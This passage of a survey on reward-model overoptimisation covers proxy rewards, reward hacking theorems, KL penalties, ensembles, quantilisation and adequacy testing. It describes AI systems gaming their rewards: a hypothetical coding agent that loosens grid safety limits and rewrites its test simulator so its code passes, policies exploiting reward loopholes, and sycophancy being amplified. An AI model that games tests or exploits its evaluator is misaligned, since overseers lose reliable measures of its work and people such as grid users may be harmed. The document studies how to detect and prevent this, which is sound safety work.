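| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward predicts true acceptance well on the starting policy's answers, with a correlation of 0.88, and it orders 92% of pairs of different answers correctly. Its only ordering mistakes are to rank C, the worst answer, above A and B. Gans shows that as λ approaches zero, the policy gives only answer C, and true acceptance falls from 0.743 to 0.4. The formula above also gives the results for intermediate values of λ.

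| λ | Share of answer C | True acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 6% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate optimisation helps because it mostly replaces B with A, and the reward model ranks those two correctly. Once B has almost gone, the remaining choice is between A and C, which the reward model ranks incorrectly. The answers and the reward model stay the same throughout training, but the comparisons that the reward model gets right become rare. Something similar may have happened on a larger scale in the experiments by Ono and colleagues, where the proxy's accuracy on the policy's current answers fell towards 50%.

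Sometimes the system also changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users gradually come to want what they watch. The measure used to choose among versions of the recommender underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings, the measure correlated at 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on true satisfaction, while the highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call their simulation suggestive, not compelling. It illustrates how large errors can go undetected in tests on a fixed dataset, because the dataset contains no users whom the new recommender has influenced.

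### When failure does not follow

Strong optimisation can work well with an imperfect value model. If the model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the proofs by Kwa and colleagues imply that more optimisation keeps bringing real gains, however inaccurate the model is. If the errors and the true value are jointly normal, the errors can even depend on the value, as long as higher scores go with better outputs before optimisation. Developers can't confirm light tails or independence from an accuracy figure, and independence probably doesn't hold for most reward models.

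An optimiser may also be unable to reach the loopholes. In best-of-n, a loophole that appears with probability p spoils fewer than 5% of the results if n is below about 0.05/p, which is 500 in the example. Other optimisers have different limits. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares several in a model world with five possible outputs, where the starting policy has an average true reward of 0.31. Best-of-n raised this to about 0.68, but then lowered it towards 0.10 as n approached 4,096. Another optimiser, a stand-in for rewording a prompt, could only shift the probabilities a limited distance in one direction. It ended at 0.60 because it couldn't concentrate probability on the output that ruined best-of-n.

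This protection depends on where the errors are. When another proxy's main error was within easy reach, the limited optimiser ended at 0.04. Limited reach can also make matters worse if the policy can get the wrong part of the reward more easily than the right part. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model trained on problems it can't yet solve, where part of the reward is for putting the answer in the right format. The model soon learns the format, while its accuracy stays near zero. A model that could already solve some of the problems would have more to gain from getting them right.

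Errors are also harmless when they depend on something the optimiser can't change. Suppose a reward model scores every answer to a question about tax two points too high. A policy that answers a single question can't exploit this error, because it has no control over which question it gets. In a longer conversation, it might raise its score by steering the user towards tax. Whether an error is safe depends on what the policy controls, so a change in the product can make an existing error in the reward model harmful.

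Finally, a limit on the proxy's error across all possible outputs would also limit how much worse the chosen output can be than the best one. If the proxy score is never more than e from the true value, the output with the highest proxy score is at most 2e worse than the best one, since the model can overrate the first by e and underrate the second by e. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes errors with such a limit from errors that only look small on tested examples and may be much larger for the policies that optimisation reaches. In the loophole example, a tester who happened to draw no loophole would find typical errors of about half a point, but any limit that covers every output must be at least 15 points.

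## Can limits on the optimiser keep an imperfect value model adequate?

Nobody can check a value model on every output an optimiser might find, so a team rarely knows how large an error the optimiser could exploit. But it can limit the optimiser. In the refund example, drawing 4 answers instead of 1,000 made the same reward model adequate. Some theorists argue that no value model people could realistically build would be safe under unlimited optimisation.

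### The case against unlimited optimisation

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and does whatever maximises a fixed proxy. The proxy is "consequentialist", meaning it scores outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. In their example, an electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes, which puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The company could forbid these two tricks, but it couldn't list every other trick in advance.

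Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference points on a scale of true value from −1 to 1. The first is the best result an agent could expect without any information about its environment or what its designer wants. For example, a robot run by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which would be useless but leave the world about as good as before. The second is the result of very capably pursuing an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. They expect this to be close to zero, because most ways of rearranging the world are worth little to anyone. An agent's performance is catastrophic if its expected value is below a threshold somewhere between these two points. A catastrophe in this sense is much worse than having a useless agent, but not necessarily the worst possible outcome.

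They then proved that if the agent stays above a threshold t, its proxy must carry at least this much information about the true values:

bits ≥ (1/a) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

Here b is the average true value from pursuing the best unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and a is the highest attainability of any outcome.

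The expression in square brackets is roughly what it takes to specify one safe outcome. The factor 1/a arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If the proxy's top-ranked outcome is safe but out of reach, the agent pursues the highest-scoring outcome it can reach, which may be a disaster. So the proxy must rank many safe outcomes at the top. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent will go through about a million before it finds one it can reach.

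### How much information the bound requires

With a threshold of 0.5 and b at 0.01, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.3 bits. Making b a hundred times smaller raises it only to 5.6 bits, so the result depends mostly on attainability.

| Attainability of the easiest outcome | Information the proxy must carry |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits (about 290 kilobytes) |
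| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits (about 290 megabytes) |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ bits (about 290 terabytes) |

A label recording which of two answers a rater preferred carries at most one bit of information. At one in a million, the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which a large company could afford. At one in a billion, people could hardly supply enough labels. A proxy can also get information from other sources, such as the text a language model learned from before its training on comparisons.

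Marklund and colleagues suggest that the amounts could be much larger, since specifying one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. But for the expression in brackets to reach one terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, b would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Pursuing an unrelated objective would have to be worth almost exactly nothing, with almost no variation. The formula alone therefore doesn't show that the bound is prohibitive in practice, though it may be.

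The theorem also assumes that values are independent across outcomes, so that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences aren't like this, since someone who dislikes a blackout at noon will also dislike one at a minute past noon, without having to specify both. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly address it by sorting outcomes into groups, with the same value for every outcome in a group and independent values for different groups. The same bound then holds, except that a is now the attainability of the group that is easiest to attain.

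They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is, so the group is no easier to reach than a single outcome. At the opposite extreme, suppose each group contains a million outcomes, and each independently has one chance in a million of being attainable. The agent can then reach at least one in a given group 63% of the time, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7. Real environments are probably somewhere in between. The theorem is good evidence that a very capable agent could need an enormous amount of information about human values, but it doesn't establish that any particular agent does.

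### Why some pressure can be better than none

Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. They start from the best policies available to an agent with no information and add a KL penalty for moving away from them. For any amount of information, however small, some proxy carrying no more than that amount lets the agent do better than an uninformed one at some level of optimisation pressure. The result requires only that some of the starting policies are sometimes truly better than others.

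The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and a suitable level of optimisation pressure both exist. A company can't use it to determine whether its reward model is such a proxy, or to find the right level of pressure. A reward model that ranked everything backwards would do harm at any level.

The exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives a more practical test. Under very light pressure, the change in average true value is proportional to the covariance between proxy score and true value among the starting policy's outputs. In the earlier example with one loophole in 10,000 outputs, the covariance is about 0.995, compared with 1 without the loophole, so light pressure helps. A team can estimate the covariance by asking people to rate a sample of ordinary outputs. The team can't use this estimate to predict how soon the gains will end, because that depends on outputs the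 sample is unlikely to include.

In November 2026 the same researchers proposed another way to measure catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it, which they call the baseline value. At the other end of their scale is the orthogonal value, the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, an orthogonal course of events might be a world of random blocks. A performance V is η-catastrophic if

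V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In one example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 7.0 has done harm, but it has undone only about a tenth of what people had built up, whereas one that achieves 0 has undone all of it. This definition would let a company state a purpose such as "improve the grid's software with almost no chance of losing more than 5% of its present value". The information bound uses the earlier definition, so it doesn't automatically apply to this one.

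### Why almost every proxy can mislead an optimiser

One might hope to build a proxy that is incomplete but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. Raising the average score on an unhackable proxy could never lower the average true reward.

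Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that gives a point each for the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because an extra point of proxy reward always makes up for a dirty kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

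The two-room proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 point under both the proxy and the owner's values. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on 90% of days scores an average of 0.9 points under the proxy and 1.9 under the owner's values, so the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic higher even though the owner values it less.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy reward is nearly always hackable when a policy can vary its probabilities continuously, as a language model can. An unhackable proxy must then either give every policy the same value or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy doesn't help.

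The result is less restrictive when there are finitely many policies, for example when a team chooses among five finished versions of a chatbot. Skalse and colleagues proved that in this case some proxy is unhackable even though it doesn't exactly match the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes a small gap in this result, which fails when the policies' average behaviours all lie on a single line. The paper also extends the main theorem to agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. Even an agent with a perfect value model could choose the worse of two policies if it mispredicts their effects.

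These theorems concern what could happen, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if it undervalues a single excellent policy, even one that no optimiser would ever find. They conclude that developers must restrict the available policies or the optimisation to prevent reward hacking, or else not optimise a reward at all.

### KL penalties and early stopping

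During training, the KL penalty lowers each answer's proxy score according to how much more likely the answer has become than it was under the starting policy. For an answer that has become 100 times as likely, the penalty subtracts log 100, or about 4.6, times the penalty constant. The policy keeps moving away from the starting policy only while the gain in proxy score exceeds the added penalty.

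Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measured how much this protection reduces performance. They repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with public models and gave 25% of the comparisons the wrong label, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. With a single reward model, they had to set the penalty constant at 0.2 to stop the reference score from falling during PPO training. A penalty that strong also noticeably lowered the policy's final reference score, because it holds the policy back from unusually good answers as well as unusually bad ones.

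A limit on KL divergence protects much better against exploits that are rare under the starting policy than against common ones. If the starting policy already gives a bad answer 5% of the time, raising that share to 50% takes 0.8 nats of divergence, less than best-of-16 sampling uses. For an answer that starts at one in a million, reaching 50% takes 6.2 nats. The protection can also fail when a reward model's scores have heavy tails.

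Teams that improve a system by editing its prompt may limit how much text each edit can change. This is a weaker safeguard, because a few words can change behaviour a great deal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a deployed system in which an automatic prompt edit raised the share of explanations that a judge model accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit had introduced vocabulary that the judge tended to accept, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

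Early stopping is simpler than a penalty. A team trains the policy for a limited time, or limits n in best-of-n, and keeps the version from before the true value began to fall. In the illustrative best-of-n curve from earlier, stopping at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence still gives 75% of the largest gain. But the team can't find the peak from the proxy score, so it has to pay people to compare several versions or find another measure that the training hasn't used.

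### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Coste and colleagues trained five on identical data, but gave each a different random starting point for its final layer and a different order of examples. The five should agree when the training data are enough to determine the score. They may disagree on unusual answers, which is a sign that at least one score is unreliable.

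The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a constant times the variance. Suppose the five models score an ordinary answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and an exploit 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8. The exploit wins on the average, 2.4 to 2.0, but loses on the lowest score, 1.0 to 1.9. It loses by more under the third method with a constant of 0.5, −1.5 to 2.0.

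Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500 answers to each question and used an ensemble of reward models to select among them. When they ranked answers by the lowest score any model gave, or by the average score with the variance subtracted, the reference score didn't fall for any number of answers. Averaging alone didn't prevent a decline when the labels were noisy. With 12,500 answers, the ensembles' reference scores were about 30% higher than those of single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy.

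In PPO training, selecting by the lowest score or subtracting the variance reduced the decline but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, so the two methods work better together than the KL penalty does alone.

Five models take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. Using the lowest score can also rule out a good answer because a single model scored it too low. A more serious weakness is that an ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members share. If the raters liked answers that invented a generous refund policy, all five models would learn to give those answers high scores, and the scores would agree. In this experiment, the wrong labels were random. Five models trained on the same systematically biased labels would probably offer much less protection.

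### Quantilisation

An optimiser can pick at random from a high-scoring fraction of outputs instead of searching for the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor proposed this method, called quantilisation, in 2016. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition. The optimiser starts with a base distribution, such as the outputs of an untrained policy. It ranks the outputs by score, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one of them with the same relative probabilities as in the base distribution.

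No output can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. With q at 1%, a disaster that the base distribution produces once in a million draws will happen at most once in 10,000. This holds even if nobody knows what the disaster is or how highly it scores. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, but a hard search by a faulty standard might find the rotten apple.

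We can test quantilisation on the same loophole example, where each loophole has a true value of −5.

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of picking a loophole | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.56 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.31 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2.23 |
| 0.01% | 100% | −5 |

The best of these settings does about as well as best-of-n at its peak of 2.35. If q is as small as the share of loopholes, the optimiser picks only loopholes. The guarantee still holds, but it is useless because it allows loopholes to become 10,000 times as likely.

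Best-of-n offers a similar guarantee, because n draws can make any output at most n times as likely. Best-of-100 and quantilisation at 1% have the same limit of 100. Quantilisation does slightly better in this example, with an expected true value of 2.31 against 2.17, but it requires more draws because a team needs a fairly large sample to know which outputs are in the top 1%.

The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution can be trusted. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such a distribution would come from, and an untrained policy that often gives dangerous answers would not qualify. The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. An agent that chooses from the top 10% at each of ten steps could make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*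 (2017) lists as an open problem how an agent could set its own threshold as it learns. The argument for quantilisation is mathematical, and none of these three works tests the method on a language model.

### Updating the value model during training

All these limits keep a policy near outputs that the value model scores accurately. A team can also retrain the value model as the policy changes. For example, it might train the policy for a week, have people compare several thousand of the new answers, add the comparisons to the value model's training data and continue. If the policy has started to invent refund rules, raters can mark those answers down.

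Marklund and colleagues consider this kind of updating a promising alternative to limiting an agent's capabilities, because the designer no longer has to specify everything in advance. The agent could also ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues' information bound covers only objectives the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes retraining the whole reward model at every round as computationally prohibitive, and proposes R2M, a method that needs less computation. R2M gives the reward model the policy's internal activations along with each answer, and updates only a small part of the reward model after each round. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares chatbot answers, R2M raised the win rate by between 5.2% and 8.0% over the same training without it. On a summarisation task, the increase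 was 6.3%.

R2M doesn't use new human labels, however. In each round it takes the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest and trains the reward model to prefer the highest. If the highest-scoring answer is an exploit, the update will reinforce the mistake. The results show that the method can help a reward model keep up with a changing policy, but a team would still need people to discover a new exploit.

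Frequent updates also make adequacy harder to establish. Each one produces a different value model, so evidence that the last version was adequate applies only indirectly to the next. After each repair, further optimisation of the policy may also expose another error.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

A team that sets a KL limit needs to know what number to choose. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* relates this number to the amount of training data. In its simplified model, the average gain in true value can't be greater than

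σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The symbols have the following meanings:

- σ is the standard deviation of true value among possible answers.
- K is the KL limit in nats.
- M is the number of comparisons the team has collected.
- p is the chance that a given answer from the pool of possible answers is relevant to a new prompt. It stands for how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to another.

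The logarithm is natural, and "min" means the smaller of the two quantities.

The formula combines two limits. If true values follow a normal distribution, a policy that moves K nats from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), even with perfect information. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The team has learned nothing about other answers, so it can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average, and here N is about 2pM.

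Suppose a team has 300,000 comparisons and p is 0.001. Then 2pM is 600, and log(601) is about 6.4. The most the team can gain is σ√12.8, or about 3.6 standard deviations. A limit of 2 nats would allow a gain of at most 2 standard deviations, so the team would forgo possible improvement. Beyond 6.4 nats, which is roughly best-of-1,600, the bound stops rising and further optimisation adds only risk. Doubling the data would raise the bound only from 3.6 to 3.8 standard deviations, so collecting more comparisons soon becomes an inefficient way to allow more optimisation.

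The same 300,000 labels carry at most 300,000 bits, far fewer than the 2.3 million that Marklund and colleagues' bound requires when attainability is one in a million. The two models differ in their details, but together they illustrate how a dataset could be much too small for unlimited optimisation and still support a large gain when optimisation is limited.

To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and trained smaller proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then found the highest reference score that each proxy could reach with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, based on √(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, while one proportional to M explained only 57.1%. Results were similar with noisy labels and with larger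 proxies.

The experiments support slow growth with the amount of data. They don't show that 6.4 nats is a safe limit for a particular product, because nobody can measure p directly. If p were 0.0001, the figure would be 4.1 nats. The formula also gives a ceiling on the gain, and a reward model with a serious flaw may start doing harm well below it. A team could use the formula to choose a range of limits to try, then have people check the resulting answers.

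### Whether an agent needs to maximise a score at all

Some alignment researchers think this discussion assumes a mistaken view of how a capable agent must work. They distinguish using a value model to train an agent from building an agent whose goal is a high score from that model. Training with rewards changes what an agent tends to do, but it need not make reward the agent's goal.

A doctor who wants high marks on a patient satisfaction form has a reason to look for ways to get them without helping her patients, and if she is clever enough, she will find some. A doctor who wants her patients to recover can also make mistakes about what helps them, but she isn't searching for treatments that would mislead her. If she suspects that a drug company's dinners are distorting her judgement, she will avoid them, because being misled would mean fewer recoveries.

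On this view, an agent's values guide its search for plans rather than being a target for the search to exploit, so they can be imperfect in many ways and still lead to good results. But an evaluator that an agent tries to maximise has to be right about every plan the agent might think of, including plans designed to deceive the evaluator. These researchers conclude that developers should train agents to care directly about the things people want and stop trying to build such evaluators.

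Critics reply that this moves the problem to an earlier stage. The information about what is good still has to come from people, and training may instil something slightly different from what they meant. A trainer who rewards the first doctor whenever her patients report feeling better may produce a doctor who wants patients to report feeling better and pursues that goal with all her ability. Critics also point out that an evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its errors. Considering only three plans doesn't by itself make an agent safe, since something must have selected those three.

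Defenders answer that training can instil the wrong goal in either kind of agent, but only an agent that maximises an evaluator has the extra problem of working against that evaluator. This seems right, but it doesn't settle which design is safer in practice, because that depends on how large each problem is. Developers don't yet have a reliable way to check which goals training has produced. Marklund and colleagues also leave this question open, noting that a system that stops learning before deployment doesn't explicitly maximise its old objective but might still behave as if it did.

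Even if the dissenters are right about how to design agents, developers still need to limit how hard they optimise against today's value models. Best-of-n sampling has no goals, yet it selects whatever the reward model scores too highly. The small language model that earned a perfect score by writing that it would solve each problem step by step probably had no intent to deceive either. A well-designed agent might avoid exploiting its own values, but errors in a value model can still shape the agent while developers use that model to select or train it.

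## How can adequacy be tested before a value model is relied on?

A team that has settled on a KL limit or a number of draws still needs evidence that its value model is adequate at that limit. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker treats "this model is adequate for this purpose in this context" as a hypothesis. Evaluators can support or undermine it by looking at how the model is built, how its parts perform, and how it does in direct and indirect tests.

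### Parker's kinds of evidence

Sometimes we can tell from a model's construction that it is inadequate for a purpose, without testing it. Parker's example is a climate model that doesn't represent the ocean's internal movements, so it can't show how they will change as the planet warms. Similarly, a judge model that reads only the first 2,000 words of a long report is inadequate for finding mistakes in the report's conclusion.

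The way a value model was built can also raise milder doubts. For example, raters may get tired late in their shifts and start choosing shorter answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a systematic shift in raters' state can affect a reward model through its labels, and then change which answers the trained policy favours. Nobody has measured the size of this effect in real systems. A team whose labels mostly came from late shifts therefore has reason to test for a length bias, but not yet to discard the model.

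People can't predict a large neural network's behaviour from its design, so it is harder to show that a value model is good from how it was built. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) compare this problem to one in medicine, where doctors often don't know how a drug works but clinical trials can still establish that it does. They argue that machine learning could borrow medicine's strategy, which would mean relying mostly on tests of performance.

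Some of those tests concern a model's parts. Engineers sometimes set a requirement for each part in advance, for example that its results stay within 5% of the observed values. A team could similarly test one criterion of a medical rubric by asking doctors whether each of 500 answers names the warning signs and comparing their marks with the judge's. Parker warns that errors in one part don't count against the whole model if another part reliably cancels them. A judge might be too lenient about warning signs and too strict about advice to see a doctor, and still give totals that are about right. This may do no harm in an audit of answers that usually contain both. But the errors can stop cancelling when a policy is optimised against the judge, because the policy can learn to satisfy the lenient criterion and neglect the strict one.

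A direct test tries the model on a sample of its intended uses. The test is stronger when the sample is larger and is drawn at random rather than from unusually easy cases. A company with a help forum could use the model to rank the answers to 300 randomly chosen questions, then have people check whether a good answer appears among the top three for each question. If one does for all 300, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding 300 times in a row.

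In reinforcement learning, each training run counts as one use of the value model, however many answers it produces. If three runs out of three go well, the true success rate could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Showing a success rate of at least 95% with the same confidence would take 59 good runs out of 59, which few teams can afford. They can instead have people examine each finished policy before release, which gives strong evidence about that run but much less about the next one.

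Sometimes a direct test is impossible or reckless. Scientists don't want to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to find out whether their model can simulate the spread of radioactive material. They can test it indirectly, on other materials in other places. Parker notes that success may be only weak evidence if the land there is simpler than the land around the reactor. Similarly, when a company tries out a reward model with best-of-16 before a long training run, success may be only weak evidence that the model is adequate for that run.

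### Why a good result may not carry over

A model that is adequate for a purpose may fit observations less well after a small change in context, whereas evaluators can expect an accurate model to fit them wherever they test it. According to Parker, a weather model that forecasts well may do worse on the same observations after a small change in method, such as using less information to estimate the starting conditions. An evaluator therefore has to work out which differences between two contexts matter.

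This is especially hard for learned models, because nobody may know which features they use. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a program that has learned to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms such as fever and loss of smell. As the virus mutates, these symptoms may become less common among patients, which would make the program less accurate. People could foresee this only if they knew that the program relied on these symptoms. Image classifiers can similarly depend on non-medical marks in a scan, and developers usually notice only when a classifier starts to make mistakes on scans without the marks.

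A reward model that has learned to reward citations, as in the earlier example, has the same weakness. Malik and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning and showed that just changing the optimiser can make earlier evidence unreliable.

### Testing for outputs that don't exist yet

Under strong optimisation, the outputs that matter are the ones the optimiser will find, which don't exist yet when a tester assembles a test set. If the optimised policy is K nats from its starting point, its typical outputs are roughly e^K times as likely as they were before. A tester who samples from the starting policy would therefore need about e^K outputs to see one like them, or about 150 for 5 nats and 22,000 for 10 nats.

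A tester can collect outputs from the optimised policy only after someone has run the optimiser, and the next version of the policy may expose different errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends evaluating the final system with adversarial prompts, safety tests, calibration checks and human judgements that were not used in training. Teams can also learn something before they run the optimiser.

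Testers can run small optimisations and extrapolate, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-60,000. Their best-of-n formula has two constants, so two measurements can fit it. On the illustrative curve from earlier, reference scores of 0.64 at n = 4 and 0.90 at n = 16 put the peak at about n = 148. If a noisy measurement gave 0.95 instead of 0.90, the estimated peak would move to well over n = 2,000. That mistake would do little harm here, because the curve is flat near its peak and the true score would still be about 0.90. Missing an error that small runs hardly ever reach is more dangerous. In the example with one loophole in 10,000 outputs, only 0.16% of best-of-16 results are loopholes, so a curve fitted to such runs would wrongly keep rising.

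Testers can search for these errors by optimising harder than the product will. Suppose the product uses best-of-16, and testers run best-of-1,000 on 100 questions and read the 100 winning answers. If all 100 are acceptable, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such winners are bad. Now suppose that answers with a certain flaw are always selected when drawn, and that the flaw is equally likely in answers to every question. The flaw must then occur in fewer than about one draw in 33,000, and would spoil fewer than 0.05% of best-of-16 results. Testers would have to read about 6,000 best-of-16 results to establish this directly.

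The harder search can miss an error if the answer containing it scores highest among 16 answers but not among 1,000, or if the error affects only a few unusual questions. Testers can also search directly for text with a high score, as Kwa and colleagues did with Starling. Finding a bad output with a high score proves that the flaw exists, but failing to find one is weak evidence that there is no flaw unless the search was at least as thorough as the optimiser's will be.

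Fresh human labels can show whether a model's answers are getting worse during training. A team might pause every few hundred steps and have people compare 400 new answers with answers from the last version the team accepted. The win rate would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so this test can detect a large decline but not a small one.

The team can get more from each label by choosing which outputs to send to raters. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proposes a method for this called envelope sampling. The developer draws outputs from a chosen distribution, has raters label them, corrects the reward with the labels and only then optimises the policy. In Gans's example with three answers, answer C is the worst but has the highest reward. Raters would see C about twice among 100 answers from the starting policy, but about 23 times among 100 from a policy with λ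 at 0.01, which is often enough to discover that the reward is wrong.

### Predicting what training will amplify

A tester can sometimes predict the effect of optimisation from outputs that already exist. For any kind of output, such as flattering answers, the earlier exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ gives

new share = old share × (average of e^(score/λ) for that kind) / (average of e^(score/λ) for all outputs)

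When the pressure is light, the change in share is proportional to

old share × (average score for that kind − average score for all outputs)

Flattery becomes more common if flattering answers score above average, even if the best honest answers score higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies this reasoning to both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. It also finds almost no amplification when the starting policy is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes, because its answers then vary too little for selection to have much effect.

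In October 2026, *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues) tested such predictions on robots. In the main task, a robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The reward model, Robometer, estimates the probability that an attempt succeeded from eight images of it. The researchers counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer instead. They measured this in the simulator, so the count didn't depend on the reward model.

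The researchers trained the policy with Robometer's scores for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, and repeated the training five times. In a comparison group, they used the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-object failures also rose by 10.9 points. With the simulator's reward, success rose by 13.9 points, and wrong-object failures rose by only 1.6 points, well within the margin of error.

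The averages before training explain what happened. The third row and the fourth column follow from the published figures.

| Outcome | Share before training | Average score | Share × (average − 0.32) | Measured change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | +5.5 | +10.2 points |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | +4.1 | +10.9 points |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | −9.6 | −21.1 points |

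The average score over all attempts was 0.32. Most failed attempts achieved little and scored low, but those that opened the wrong drawer scored higher because they looked like progress. Training therefore made both successes and wrong-drawer attempts more common, and low-scoring failures less common. Scaling the fourth column to match the total change gives +12.1 points for success and +9.0 for the wrong drawer, both within the measured margins.

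An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the problem. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time. Against wrong-object failures alone, the figure was 53.9%, hardly better than chance. The overall figure is an average in which each kind of failure counts according to how common it is:

0.17 × 53.9% + 0.83 × 91.4% = 85.0%

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall score would still have been about 76%. So the overall score hid the errors on the subset that training amplified.

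A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, led to a similar rise of 11.6 points. The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm, where wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of 120 attempts before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's reward.

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that a team can run before training. The team runs the starting policy once, labels each attempt by outcome, and scores all of them. It then compares the average score of the failure it fears with that of the attempts this failure could replace. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, while a single training run took 5,040. If no simulator records the outcomes, a person can label them by watching the videos.

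Choosing the right comparison takes some understanding of the task. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so when it didn't stack the target, it mostly stacked the decoy instead. The researchers therefore compared those two outcomes. Before training, they predicted that Robometer would amplify the wrong choice in only one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

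The check was right in all nine main studies, and seven of its predictions were made before training. In a set of smaller experiments, where the only choice was among fixed sources of randomness for the policy, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89.

When the check gives a warning, weaker optimisation is a poor remedy here, because wrong-object failures grew with KL divergence at every stage. The researchers instead changed the reward. After each simulated attempt, they put back every object that the instruction didn't name, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. Attempts on the wrong drawer then looked like failures and scored 0.19 on average. Training with the new reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points.

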